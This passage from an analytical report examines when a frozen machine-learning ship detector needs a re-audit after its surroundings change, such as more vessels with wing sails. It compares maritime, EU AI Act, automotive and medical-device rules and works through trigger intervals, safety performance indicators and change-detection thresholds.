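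Each example is a change someone makes to the ship, its documents or its shore station. Moving the ship to another ocean would probably count, because the ConOps includes the area of operation, but other ships being fitted with wing sails would not.

This gives owners an incentive to keep a detector that misses ships with sails. If the manufacturer retrains the detector on images of those ships, the new version is a software replacement and may well require an additional survey, which an owner avoids by keeping the old version.

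SOLAS itself is binding. Its regulation I/11 requires the master or owner to report an accident or a newly discovered defect that affects the ship's safety, and the government then investigates whether a survey is necessary. The regulation would clearly apply after a collision. Before a collision, a manufacturer could argue that a detector that works exactly as delivered has no defect. A government could reply that equipment that misses three in ten ships of a common type is defective whatever the reason. The government's reading seems better for safety, but the regulation does not settle the point. It also does not require anyone to report a defect until someone discovers it.

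A MASS certificate loses its validity only if the owner misses a survey, the certificate lacks a required endorsement, or the ship moves to another country's flag. A change in the traffic the ship meets does not invalidate the certificate.

### When an assumption stops being true

The provision closest to drift covers the operational phase. Someone should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if a change to the "initial assumptions, systems and equipment" alters the ConOps in any way. The word "assumptions" might cover drift, because by 2031 the traffic no longer looks roughly like the test images.

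However, the risk assessment must be repeated only if the changed assumption also leads to a change in the ConOps. IMO's framework for that document covers wind, sea state, visibility, day and night, communications coverage and traffic. Its example of a traffic condition is a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship counts as one ship with or without sails, so the ConOps stays correct and the risk assessment does not have to be repeated.

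An approval can close this gap. The operational envelope in the ConOps should contain "any other factors that have a significant impact on MASS operations". A manufacturer and a government could record under this heading which types of vessel the detector was tested on and in which year. If other types then became more common, the document would no longer match the traffic, and someone would have to amend it. The Code allows this but does not require it, so whether the gap is closed depends on how carefully people write the ConOps in 2026.

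Under a narrower provision, the owner or operator should re-evaluate the ConOps after "hardware, software, operational or management changes to the MASS or ROC" (remote operations centre). A new route would be an operational change, but new equipment on other ships changes neither the MASS nor the ROC.

An annex to the Code has broader wording. Its table lists the documents for each step of approval, and some are due again during operation "in case of changes in the approved concept, assumptions and conditions". This wording doesn't mention the ConOps, so a change in traffic might be enough to make them due again. These documents are the drawings, the risk assessment, the summary of which tasks people and machines perform, and the approval basis with its list of actions. Test reports appear only under the testing step.

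Someone could therefore update every document on that list without showing the detector an image of a ship with sails, though a careful assessor would do more. Under the Code's chapter on risk assessment, the effectiveness of safety measures should be verified according to the test plan, so repeating a risk assessment that relies on the detector could lead to new tests. The government may decide how much work is necessary.

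IMO's example of changed assumptions is a company adding a second ship to a remote operations centre approved to control one. The company makes that change deliberately and on a known date. But ships with sails can become common gradually, without anyone deciding it, and the Code does not make anyone responsible for noticing.

### Testing over the life of the software

The chapter on software contains a principle that applies whether or not anything changes. It says the continued effectiveness of software should be "subject to testing and assurance across their entire lifecycles". The same applies to the software's robustness within its domain of use. A detector that now finds only 70% of ships of a common type has become less effective, even though its code is the same. On a natural reading, the principle means someone should still be testing it in 2031.

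The principle sets no interval or threshold and does not require recent data. It is also unclear who should do the testing, because the Code's accountability principle covers entities that develop, deploy or operate software, which for the bearing sensor could be three different companies. Each might assume that one of the others was monitoring the miss rate. IMO adds that approval should take the software principles into account, so a government might accept a manufacturer's plan for later tests, and would then have to check that the tests took place.

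Governments may make this specific by attaching conditions to an approval to maintain the agreed level of safety. These conditions should be determined during the approval process, documented, and shared with those affected. For example, a condition could require the operator to label 500 randomly chosen encounters each year. Koch and colleagues likewise require the authority to set conditions for a re-audit when the component passes.

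Several other provisions that seem relevant to drift would do little about it. The Code's definition of monitoring concerns changes in the state of the MASS and its components. Its chapter on alerts includes an alarm for a critical system that leaves or is about to leave its ODD, but the bearing sensor in the 2031 case is still within its ODD. The crew should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, using "timely indicators of task status". An indicator can confirm that the detector is running but can't show the officer which ships the detector has missed.

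The rules on data storage are more useful. Systems should log enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and the government can request the logs. The minimum storage period is 30 days. If the log includes images, a surveyor at an annual survey could check the latest month of images for ships the system missed. The surveyor could not compare these images with ones from the previous summer unless the operator had chosen to keep those longer. At the camera's full rate, 30 days come to about 39 million images, so a long-term archive would need to keep only a sample.

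The shipping company's safety management system, the procedures by which it runs its ships, should also include internal checks on whether the procedures for autonomous functions are effective. Measuring the detector's recall could be one of these checks, but the Code leaves the company free to choose others.

### The path to a binding code

According to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO intends to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The work is to draw on an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice.

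As of October 2026, that phase has no framework. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how it should work. The committee invited proposals for its next session, in December 2026. Several delegations considered entry into force in 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

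A detector approved in 2026 could spend six to ten years in service before the binding code applies. What people report in the meantime may determine whether that code contains a useful trigger for re-audits. The draft instructions for December include a reporting template, with a list of data fields, and specifications for a shared data repository. If the template included fields for the miss rate by vessel type and date, regulators would have evidence about ageing detectors that nobody has today. If it only covers accidents and equipment failures, regulators will learn about drift mainly from collisions.

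In the views IMO has recorded so far, delegations have concentrated on other matters, namely the training of masters and remote operators, communication networks, and the limited capacity of developing countries. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea proposed standardized data collection with strict deadlines. Another view was that reporting should not be too burdensome, which could be an argument against labelling images every year.

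In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis defends the voluntary approach on behalf of the classification society DNV, arguing that applications vary widely and that safety frameworks need practical experience to mature. Kasimatis lists system performance and the use of operational experience among the open questions. Flag states and classification societies will continue to assess projects case by case, so the same detector could have an annual test on a ship under one flag and none on a ship under another.

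### Guidance from classification societies

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) comes closer to a direct answer. The French classification society lists five cases in which it may require a reassessment of risk, bias and impact:

- an update in the sensitivity of the data;
- an update in the complexity of the system;
- new regulatory requirements;
- a "new operational environment";
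- "significant performance degradation".

The last two cases can apply even if no one has changed the model, so a manufacturer can't dismiss them by pointing out that the weights are the same as on the day of approval.

However, the document is a guidance note, under which reassessment "may be required to the satisfaction of the Society". It also does not cover integrating machine learning systems into larger systems. An assessor of the bearing sensor could use it for ship recognition but would need other guidance on how a missed ship affects the rest of the bridge.

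A different ocean is clearly a new operational environment, but it is harder to say whether a familiar route becomes one when ships with wing sails start using it. Bureau Veritas defines the ODD by operational and environmental conditions, and all of those still hold in 2031. One could argue that traffic is part of the environment and that its composition has changed. An owner could answer that ships change a little every year, so by this reasoning the environment would always be new. Both readings are defensible without a measure of how much change is enough.

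Performance degradation is a better trigger because it refers to the harm itself. The guidance gives no general figure for "significant". The deployer (the organization that operates and supervises the system) should set acceptance criteria for the metrics it records during use. These criteria should be as stringent as possible, and Bureau Veritas can reject them. For example, it might consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 too lenient.

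In the 2031 case, overall recall would still be 98.1%, so a deployer with a minimum of 95% would see no significant degradation. A separate criterion for each type of vessel would reveal the degradation, but only if someone had thought to treat ships with sails as a type.

The deployer would also have to know the error rate. A sample Bureau Veritas log for one hour of heavy rain shows a mean error rate of 0.064 against a limit of 0.08, and a mean confidence of 82% against a minimum of 80%. A program can calculate confidence immediately, but it needs labelled images to calculate the error rate. The blur experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that deployers who rely on confidence instead may notice a decline too late.

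Bureau Veritas makes the deployer responsible for most of the work. The deployer should monitor the inputs for data drift and the outputs for declining performance, and should document drift as a significant event. It should also specify how often to reassess, for example annually, and what triggers a reassessment. The example triggers are new regulations and new data sources, so a deployer that copied them would leave out drift. When an incident calls for a corrective update, the deployer should report the incident to the provider, the company that developed the system. The classification society might learn of the incident only when it inspects the records.

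Reassessing risk is also different from repeating the approval test. The bias assessment covers "underrepresentation of operational scenarios", which fits a lack of images of ships with sails. But an assessor could note the omission, add a warning to the manual and finish without measuring recall. The guidance is stricter for model updates. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle, and the maintenance report should include new evaluation and validation results. As under the MASS Code, replacing the detector can therefore lead to more testing than keeping it.

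The strongest measure in the Bureau Veritas guidance is a new approval, which should follow "when changes impact the operational context, or part of it". This provision appears among those on maintenance updates. The guidance defines the operational context as a document made up of the ConOps, the operational envelope and the ODD. Sails on other ships do not change that document, whereas a move to another ocean would require a new approval if it meant amending the document. The guidance therefore handles the move, which is the easier case, much better than the original case of sails on other ships.

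Under one record-keeping provision, the provider and deployer should document when they collected each data set and what biases it may have. In the sample entry, the images were taken between January 2023 and December 2024, mostly in daylight. An auditor reading this in 2031 would know that the data contain no ship built after 2024.

According to Kasimatis, DNV's own assurance frameworks turn the MASS Code's goals into safety cases for individual projects. They cover concept and system qualification, class notations, remote operations, management systems and operator competence. Kasimatis does not name any event after approval that would reopen a safety case. For now, Bureau Veritas' two cases give an assessor a stronger basis for asking about an unaltered detector.

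### Changes to the world under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk and imposes most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. Bureau Veritas gives medical devices and autonomous vehicles as examples. The duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

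Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as "a change to an AI system", made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose.

A change in the world alone is very probably not a substantial modification. Read literally, the definition excludes the 2031 case, because the traffic changed and the AI system did not. Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory explanation, could support a broader reading because it refers to "a change" that may affect compliance without stating what has to change. But its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, and a recital can't extend the definition in an article. The intended purpose offers another argument, because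 it includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specified. That argument might cover an owner who uses the detector somewhere the instructions exclude, but not one who goes on using it exactly as before.

Providers still have duties when a system's environment changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle, and the instructions must state the system's level of accuracy. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider of risks. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that the system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

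The Act therefore requires the provider to reassess a high-risk system even when the system has not changed. An outside body need not be involved, and the provider could conclude that nothing is wrong. For example, if the bearing sensor were a high-risk system with a stated accuracy of 95%, its provider could cite an overall recall of 98.1%. Whether the provider must check the sensor's performance on ships with sails separately would depend on the risk assessment and the monitoring plan.

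Certificates provide a second route to reassessment. A certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organization, lasts at most five years for AI in products that other EU laws regulate and four years for uses that the Act lists. Extending it requires a reassessment. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, however, providers assess their own systems and receive no certificate that could expire.

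### Why the AI Act hardly reaches ship equipment

Very little of this applies directly at sea. EU approval of ship equipment comes under the Marine Equipment Directive, 2014/90/EU. The AI Act lists that directive in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts high-risk systems in products under Section B from nearly all of the Act's duties. Article 105 instead amends the directive so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and risk management, when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment.

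Article 105 does not include the provisions on post-market monitoring, corrective action and new conformity assessments, because they are in other parts of the Act. The Commission could still write similar provisions into a standard for a particular kind of equipment. Until it does, the AI Act does not directly require manufacturers of marine equipment to monitor drift.

The directive itself mainly regulates equipment at the time of installation, when it must meet the international requirements then in force. That makes sense for a lifejacket or a fire door, whose performance doesn't depend on what other ships look like.

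The bearing sensor probably falls outside even this arrangement. The directive covers equipment that international conventions require the flag state to approve, but Koch and colleagues found that IMO had no performance standard for ordinary colour cameras. The AI Act's own list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for shipping. If neither route applies, the sensor is not a high-risk system, and its manufacturer has none of the duties described above, even though the sensor may help to prevent collisions.

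### Cars and medical devices

Rules for automated cars put more weight on what happens after approval. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. In countries that apply it, manufacturers must have processes for monitoring safety-relevant incidents in cars already on the road, addressing the gaps these incidents reveal, and updating the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents to the approval authority. These duties apply whether or not the software has changed.

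The trigger is usually an incident, though, so a detector's performance can decline for some time before the rule has any effect. Two voluntary standards are meant to catch problems earlier. ISO 21448 includes field monitoring for risks unknown at release, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including measures during operation. A manufacturer that follows them would have reason to check its detector when electric scooters appear on the streets. It would do this itself, without a new assessment by the authority.

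Much like the EU's AI Act, American medical device rules separate changes to the product from events in use. On the usual route to market, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for a significant change to the device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use, a list that does not include changes in the patients. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow increase in missed findings may never produce a case that someone traces to the software.

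In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It noted that changes in clinical practice, patients and data inputs can affect performance, and it asked what should trigger a closer evaluation. The request imposes no duties, and neither does the draft life-cycle document that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, issued in April 2026.

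Both the UN regulation and the AI Act require the manufacturer or provider to collect evidence from the field, whereas Bureau Veritas assigns most of the monitoring to the deployer. This matters for rare types of vessel. Suppose a ship meets ten vessels with wing sails in a year and its detector misses three of them. Even if the crew notices, the owner may attribute the misses to chance. A manufacturer with the same detector on 200 such ships could have 600 misses to examine, provided the owners share their data. A shipowner knows the route and the weather better, but a manufacturer can much more easily recognize a pattern in the misses.

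The table compares what each regime offers if the model stays the same and only its surroundings change.

| Regime and legal force | Who has to act | What can start a reassessment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS regulation I/11 (binding) | Master or owner reports; flag state investigates | An accident or a discovered defect | Unclear whether drift is a defect |
| MASS Code (voluntary) | Flag state; owner and software companies | Scheduled surveys; changed assumptions that alter the ConOps; life-cycle testing | No required interval or threshold for tests on new images |
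| Bureau Veritas (class guidance) | Deployer; the society may require reassessment | New operational environment; significant performance degradation | Deployer chooses the triggers; "significant" has no general figure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding, duties from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider; notified body where there is a certificate | Evidence that the system no longer complies; expiry of the certificate | Drift is not a substantial modification; most duties do not apply directly to marine equipment |
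| UN Regulation No. 157 (binding where countries apply it) | Car manufacturer | Safety-relevant incidents | Slow decline without incidents |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Car manufacturer | New risks found in the field | No renewed assessment by an authority |
| US medical device rules (binding) | Device manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | No new clearance when only the patients change |
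| FDA request and IMDRF draft (not binding) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No duty to reassess |

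## When a re-audit should start

Most current rules don't make clear whether an unaltered detector needs a re-audit when only its surroundings have changed. An authority can settle much of this in advance by attaching triggers to the first approval. A trigger is a date, an event or a measured value that requires someone to decide whether a re-audit is necessary.

In M4, the last step of Koch and colleagues' main audit, the authority sets separate re-audit conditions for each component that has passed. A condition can be a date or an event. Scheduled dates are included to catch drift. The procedure treats both the frozen model and its ODD as unchanging, so only regular tests can show whether the component still fits reality. Koch and colleagues do not propose a particular interval.

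The events in M4 are direct changes to the component, such as software updates and new hardware. For the bearing sensor, any change to the camera leads to a re-audit. If the manufacturer extends ship recognition to sea marks, it needs a new model, and the authority must test the new classes as well as everything the old model could do.

### Who would notice a change outside the ship

The chapter on re-audits is broader, since its introduction includes "external changes in the operational design domain" among the possible reasons for a re-audit. In the first step, R1, the authority must keep a list of all approved components, particularly in case an outside influence makes one unreliable. In their 2024 article, Koch and colleagues likewise distinguish "intrinsically" motivated criteria, such as a software update, from "extrinsically motivated" ones, such as environmental change.

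Step R1 refers back to step M4 for outside influences, but the events in M4 are all changes to the component itself. Like the MASS Code, the study and the article don't make anyone responsible for noticing an outside change. The authority's list shows which detectors are in service, but not what ships they encounter at sea.

### Dates, events and measurements

A fixed date starts the re-audit without anyone having to detect a change. A re-audit due in June 2029 takes place whether or not the fleet has changed, the lens has aged or the authority has redefined "ship", and no company can argue that the trigger hasn't occurred. The owner can also budget for it and combine it with a survey that is due anyway. But the date doesn't take account of changes in conditions at sea. The owner pays to confirm an old result if the route hasn't changed, and the crew may sail for years with a poor detector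 and a valid certificate if the route changes a month after the audit.

Listed events let the authority act before harm occurs. An owner usually knows about a new camera or route weeks ahead, so the re-audit can come before the first voyage. But a list contains only what its author foresaw. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a way to reduce such omissions. For each claim about a system's safety, they look for "defeaters", or reasons the claim might not hold. If the claim is that the test images resemble the ships on a route, its defeaters include new ship types, a different port and a different camera. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds new laws, standards and best practices as reasons to revise a safety argument. These belong on the list because a new legal definition can change which answers are right even if the images stay the same.

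Many outside changes are also gradual, so no single date marks when to re-audit. The number of ships with sails, for example, has been growing for years. An authority can set a limit that triggers a re-audit, such as when a vessel type that was absent from the test images reaches 1% of encounters on the route, but this requires someone to count the ships.

Incidents have dates, but they are rare and come late. Suppose a ship's detector misses three sailing ships a year, and one miss in 1,000 leads to a near-collision that the crew reports. On average, one ship would produce such a report less than once every 300 years. A fleet of 200 ships with the same detector would produce one about every 20 months.

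Measured values are the most direct sign of harm, since they show a fall in recall whatever its cause. They can therefore reveal changes nobody thought to list, such as a film of salt on the lens. Their main drawbacks are that labelling is expensive and data on rare vessels are scarce. They also cover only what is in the reference data, so a recall estimate based on AIS leaves out boats without transponders.

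| Change | Fixed date | Listed event | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | Late | Before first use | After enough encounters |
| Salt film on the lens | Late, or never if the crew cleans the lens before the test | No | Yes |
| More ships with sails | Yes, if the test images are recent | Only if someone counts them | Only with separate figures for each vessel type |
| New minimum size for "ship" | Late | On the day of the change | Only after people label images by the new rule |
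| More small boats without AIS | Yes, if the test includes them | No | Only from randomly chosen images |

An approval therefore needs all three kinds of trigger. The fixed date matters most where the other two depend on people who may not be watching for them.

### How long the interval can be

An authority can derive the longest safe interval from the component's margin above its criterion. Let r₀ be recall at the audit, c the criterion, and v the fastest credible loss of recall per year. After t years, recall is at least r₀ − vt, so the component meets its criterion until t = (r₀ − c) / v. The re-audit must start earlier than that by L, the time needed to detect the loss, complete the audit and act on the result. The interval is therefore

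T = (r₀ − c) / v − L.

In the fictitious audit, the bearing sensor's detector found 980 of 984 ships, or 99.6%. True recall could be a little lower, so 99.0%, the lower end of the confidence interval, is a safer figure. That leaves a margin of 4.0 percentage points above the 95% criterion. If it takes six months to collect and label new images, three months to test and decide, and three months to supply and install a correction, L is one year.

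Nobody has measured v for a ship's camera, so it has to be an assumption too. One way to choose a value is to imagine a new vessel type that the detector finds only 70% of the time. If that type's share of traffic grows by 3.4 percentage points a year, overall recall falls by about 1 point a year. The interval is then 4.0 / 1 − 1 = 3 years.

| Assumed loss per year | Recall reaches 95% after | Re-audit must start after |
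|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8 years | 7 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 3 years |
| 2 points | 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 points | 1 year | 0 years |

The result depends heavily on the quantity people know least about. The seven years in the first row is not a recommendation.

 A cautious authority would start with a short interval and lengthen it only when measurements from real voyages support a lower rate.

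Tying the interval to the margin also lets better detectors go longer before a re-audit. If the detector had missed 20 of the 984 ships instead of 4, it would still have passed comfortably, with a recall of 98.0%. But the lower end of its confidence interval would be about 96.9%, and at a loss of 1 point a year its re-audit would have to start after 11 months instead of three years. The authority can tell the two cases apart only if it records the counts as well as the pass.

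A detector can have a margin overall but none for one vessel type. If it finds 70% of ships with sails and the 95% criterion applies to them separately, it fails from the first day. The authority should therefore calculate a re-audit interval for each stratum (each part of the ODD that it tests separately) and use the shortest.

The formula does not work when the change is sudden. Suppose the owner moves the ship to a coast where a quarter of all vessels are small boats, and the detector finds 70% of those. Recall falls to 92.2% on the first day. If the move comes at a random point in a three-year interval, the re-audit starts 18 months later on average, and the correction arrives a year after that. Even with annual re-audits, the average wait for one to start would be six months. A new route therefore has to be on the list of events that trigger a re-audit.

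### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have a method for turning measurements into triggers. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims in that argument. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), an SPI combines a measured value with a threshold, and a violation of the threshold means that the associated claim is false. A measured miss rate of 1% is not an SPI by itself because it has no threshold.

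For the bearing sensor, one claim could be that the detector finds at least 95% of each vessel type, measured by recall on a monthly sample of labelled encounters. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) also links indicators to the assumptions in a safety case, so another indicator could track the assumption that ships with sails make up less than 1% of traffic. An operator could check this by counting ships, without knowing how many the detector had missed.

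The threshold should follow from the consequences of a miss. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the acceptable probability of a miss in a single image from the acceptable failure rate of a vehicle function that detects road signs.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give warning before a serious loss. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Because a claim can be false even while its indicator is satisfied, the paper also proposes indicators that check the other indicators. One records every system-level loss that occurred without an earlier violation at a lower level. On a ship, a near-collision with an undetected vessel after months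 of good figures would show that the figures were the wrong ones to track.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested an indicator for a detector of traffic cones. At design time, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. In a driving simulator, their program counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in an image. It then divided its judgement of each group of ten images into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

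belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Here r is the number of images without a violation and s is the number with one. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 83% and an uncertainty of 17%. If three of the ten have violations, belief is 58% and disbelief is 25%. The update rule raises confidence in the safety claim gradually after good results and lowers it immediately after a violation.

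The choice of threshold matters a great deal, because a detector that missed three of every ten cones in every image would never violate the indicator. The simulator supplied the true position of each cone, whereas a ship's operator would have to pay people to label images.

The uncertainty term is useful for rare vessels. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The paper applies this method to an object detector for road scenes to show that a single failure rate hides weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data. By the formula above, a vessel type with no labelled encounters has an uncertainty of 100%, and one with 984 has 0.2%. An authority could treat a type with high uncertainty as untested and require the operator to collect more images of it.

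### Setting the alarm threshold

A low threshold leads to false alarms and a high one to late alarms. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev expressed this trade-off as a single loss, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives as

loss = P(alarm before the change) + λ · E[delay after the change],

where λ is the cost of one unit of delay relative to a false alarm. If the change is equally likely to begin in any period that has not yet seen it, the best rule is to calculate the probability p that it has already happened and raise an alarm when p reaches a fixed threshold.

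Finding the exact threshold takes numerical work, but a simpler comparison gives a rough value. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and D the expected harm from waiting another month if the change has happened. An alarm is worthwhile when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + D).

Suppose an unnecessary inquiry costs €5,000, an unnecessary re-audit costs €100,000, and a month's delay adds €45,000 of expected harm. The inquiry should then start when p exceeds 10%, and the re-audit when p exceeds 69%.

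To turn these probabilities into a number of missed ships, suppose the operator labels 100 random, independent encounters each month. The miss rate is 0.4% before a harmful change and 5% after it, and such a change has a 2% chance of occurring each month. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities after the first month.

| Missed ships among 100 | Probability of a harmful change | Response |
|---|---|---|
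| 1 | 0.2% | None |
| 2 | 3% | None |
| 3 | 29% | Inquiry |
| 4 | 84% | Re-audit |

If nothing has changed, three or more misses occur in about 0.8% of months, so one ship would have a false alarm roughly every 11 years. If the miss rate has risen to 5%, three or more misses occur in 88% of months. But across 200 ships, the same rule would cause about 19 false alarms a year. A manufacturer that monitors a whole fleet should therefore pool the data before applying a threshold.

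The costs in this example are invented, and a month of added collision risk is hard to price, but halving or doubling that price doesn't change the required numbers of misses. The assumed frequency of harmful change matters more. If it is 0.5% a month instead of 2%, each response requires one more miss.

Evidence can also build up over several months. Two misses in one month are not enough for an inquiry, but if the operator carries the probability forward from month to month, three such months in a row raise it to 3%, 7% and then 13%. A rule applied to each month separately would never trigger an inquiry for such months, but *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that this kind of rule gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

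Labelling 100 encounters a month may be too expensive for a small operator. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) describes a rule with two thresholds for cases where observations cost money. The upper threshold determines when to raise the alarm, and the lower one determines when to collect data. An operator could stop labelling while the probability of a change was very low. That probability grows with every month without labels, so labelling would eventually resume.

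### Why a short inquiry should come first

The main argument for holding an inquiry before a re-audit is the large difference between the two thresholds. An inquiry takes so little work that weak evidence is enough to start one, and many alarms will have a simple explanation. Someone can check within days whether the lens was dirty, the labels were right, and other ships with the same detector had similar misses.

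The 2021 definition of SPIs gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres. When a vehicle has such an incident, the manufacturer has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether it was the one allowed for or part of a trend. Herd and Heinemann similarly suggest acting only when a loss of confidence persists over a minimum number of observations. That makes sense for monthly figures, but a near-collision should lead to an inquiry straight away.

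An inquiry can also become a way to dismiss alarms without good reason, especially if the company that would pay for the re-audit runs the inquiry. The authority should therefore set a deadline, such as 30 days, and start the re-audit if nobody has explained the alarm with data by then. Some triggers need no inquiry. If the owner has fitted a new camera, the cause is already known, and Koch and colleagues require a re-audit in any case.

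### Who holds the facts and who has to report them

Drift is hard to notice partly because no single organization has all the relevant facts. The authority may know that its test set contained no ships with sails, while the operator knows that two pass the ferry every morning. Each also has some reason not to share what it knows.

| Organization | What it is likely to know | Why it might stay silent |
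|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Content of the training images; complaints from all customers; performance of newer versions | Cost of correcting every installed detector; liability |
| Ship operator | Route and traffic; near-collisions; cleaning and replacement of cameras | Cost of a re-audit; restrictions on the ship |
| Classification society | Survey findings from many ships and manufacturers | Shipowners pay its fees and can move to a competitor |
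| Authority | Test images and exact results; list of approved components | A failed re-audit may cast doubt on its own approval |

A duty to report defects does little about this, because an owner who labels no images won't discover any defects. It would be better to require the operator to report routine facts at fixed dates, whether or not anyone finds them alarming. These could include the number of vessels of each type, the misses in its labelled sample and any work on the camera. The classification society could compare these reports with the ship's logs at the annual survey.

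The manufacturer should report failures that other customers have found. It should also report any new version that does clearly better on a particular vessel type, since this suggests that the old version is weak there. Only the manufacturer can compile a list of failures for the whole fleet. It should do so even if it objects that the original audit treated its product as a black box and required no such disclosures, because the list reveals little about how the model works.

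The authority should tell operators which vessel types its test images contained, and should decide on each trigger by a published deadline. It would not need a live feed from every ship. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and a record of how companies handled violations. A missing report should itself count as a trigger, so that not reporting is no longer the easiest option for operators.

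### Restrictions before the verdict

Koch and colleagues' chapter on re-audits does not state whether a ship may go on using the component between the trigger and the verdict. On the timetable assumed above, that period could last nine months. If a ship met 1,000 vessels a month, 5% of them with sails, and its detector missed 30% of those with sails, it would miss 135 in nine months, and a fleet of 200 such ships would miss 27,000.

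Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for automated vehicles that range from reducing speed, to limiting where the vehicles may drive, to grounding the whole fleet. How quickly a company must respond depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. At sea, reducing speed may help less than expected. If two ships are two nautical miles apart and heading straight toward each other at 15 knots each, slowing one to 10 knots gains them only 48 seconds. Keeping the ship out of certain waters works better if the unfamiliar vessels are concentrated there.

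Switching the detector off is not always the safest choice, because the crew then loses the bearings of the ships it does find. If the detector only supports an officer who keeps a lookout, a written warning that names the vessel types in question may be enough during the inquiry. If an autopilot relies on the data, the owner should disconnect the autopilot from the detector as soon as the trigger occurs, since nobody may be watching when the detector misses a ship. If the inquiry confirms the problem, the authority can add limits on routes or order the owner to switch the detector off.

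Severe restrictions at the first sign of trouble would give operators another reason not to report it, so early restrictions should be as light as safety allows. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that restrictions may not prevent losses. The operator should therefore keep labelling images while restrictions are in force, and the authority should tighten the restrictions if the misses continue.

Under Koch and colleagues' procedure, the authority must also review and revise the triggers at every re-audit. If a near-collision was the first sign that a detector missed ships with sails, the next approval should require the operator to count those ships and report recall on them separately.

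## How much a re-audit should cover

A near-collision with a ship that has wing sails casts doubt on ship recognition, but the authority still has to decide whether anything else needs testing. In step R2 of Koch and colleagues' procedure, the authority chooses whether to re-audit one component, several connected components, or the whole product. The conditions attached to the first approval should guide this choice, but the study gives no general rule. Whatever is re-audited passes if it meets the success criteria again.

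A narrow re-audit saves money. According to Koch and colleagues, one advantage of dividing a product into modules is that a manufacturer can improve one component and have only that component tested. Whether this is safe depends on where the component's output goes.

### Following the output

In the bearing sensor, ship recognition sends boxes to the bearing component and receives nothing back. If the manufacturer changes only the formula that converts pixels into degrees, ship recognition still draws the same boxes, so the authority can leave it out of the re-audit. This does not hold if the new formula is so slow that it takes computing time away from ship recognition.

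A change to ship recognition can affect the bearing component. Suppose a new version finds as many ships as the old one but places its boxes too far to the right, by 20 pixels on a ship 100 pixels wide. The evaluator still counts every box as a hit, so recall stays the same. But the bearings are now wrong by about 1.6° near the centre of the image, even though the bearing component hasn't changed. A re-audit of ship recognition alone would miss this error.

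New kinds of output cause a similar problem. If the manufacturer extends ship recognition to sea marks, the bearing component also receives boxes around buoys. It may report the buoys as ships in its data stream, and an autopilot could then try to give way to one.

A re-audit should therefore cover the changed component and everything that uses its output, unless someone has shown that the output stays within the range on which the next component was tested. For the bearing sensor, an auditor can check this by running the old and new versions of ship recognition on the same images and comparing the final bearings. Koch and colleagues mention that testing both components together could save time.

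| Change | Ship recognition | Bearing component |
|---|---|---|
| New formula for converting pixels to degrees | No test, if the computer keeps up | Full test |
| Camera mounted at a new angle | Test if ships now look different in the image | Full test, because it uses the installation data |
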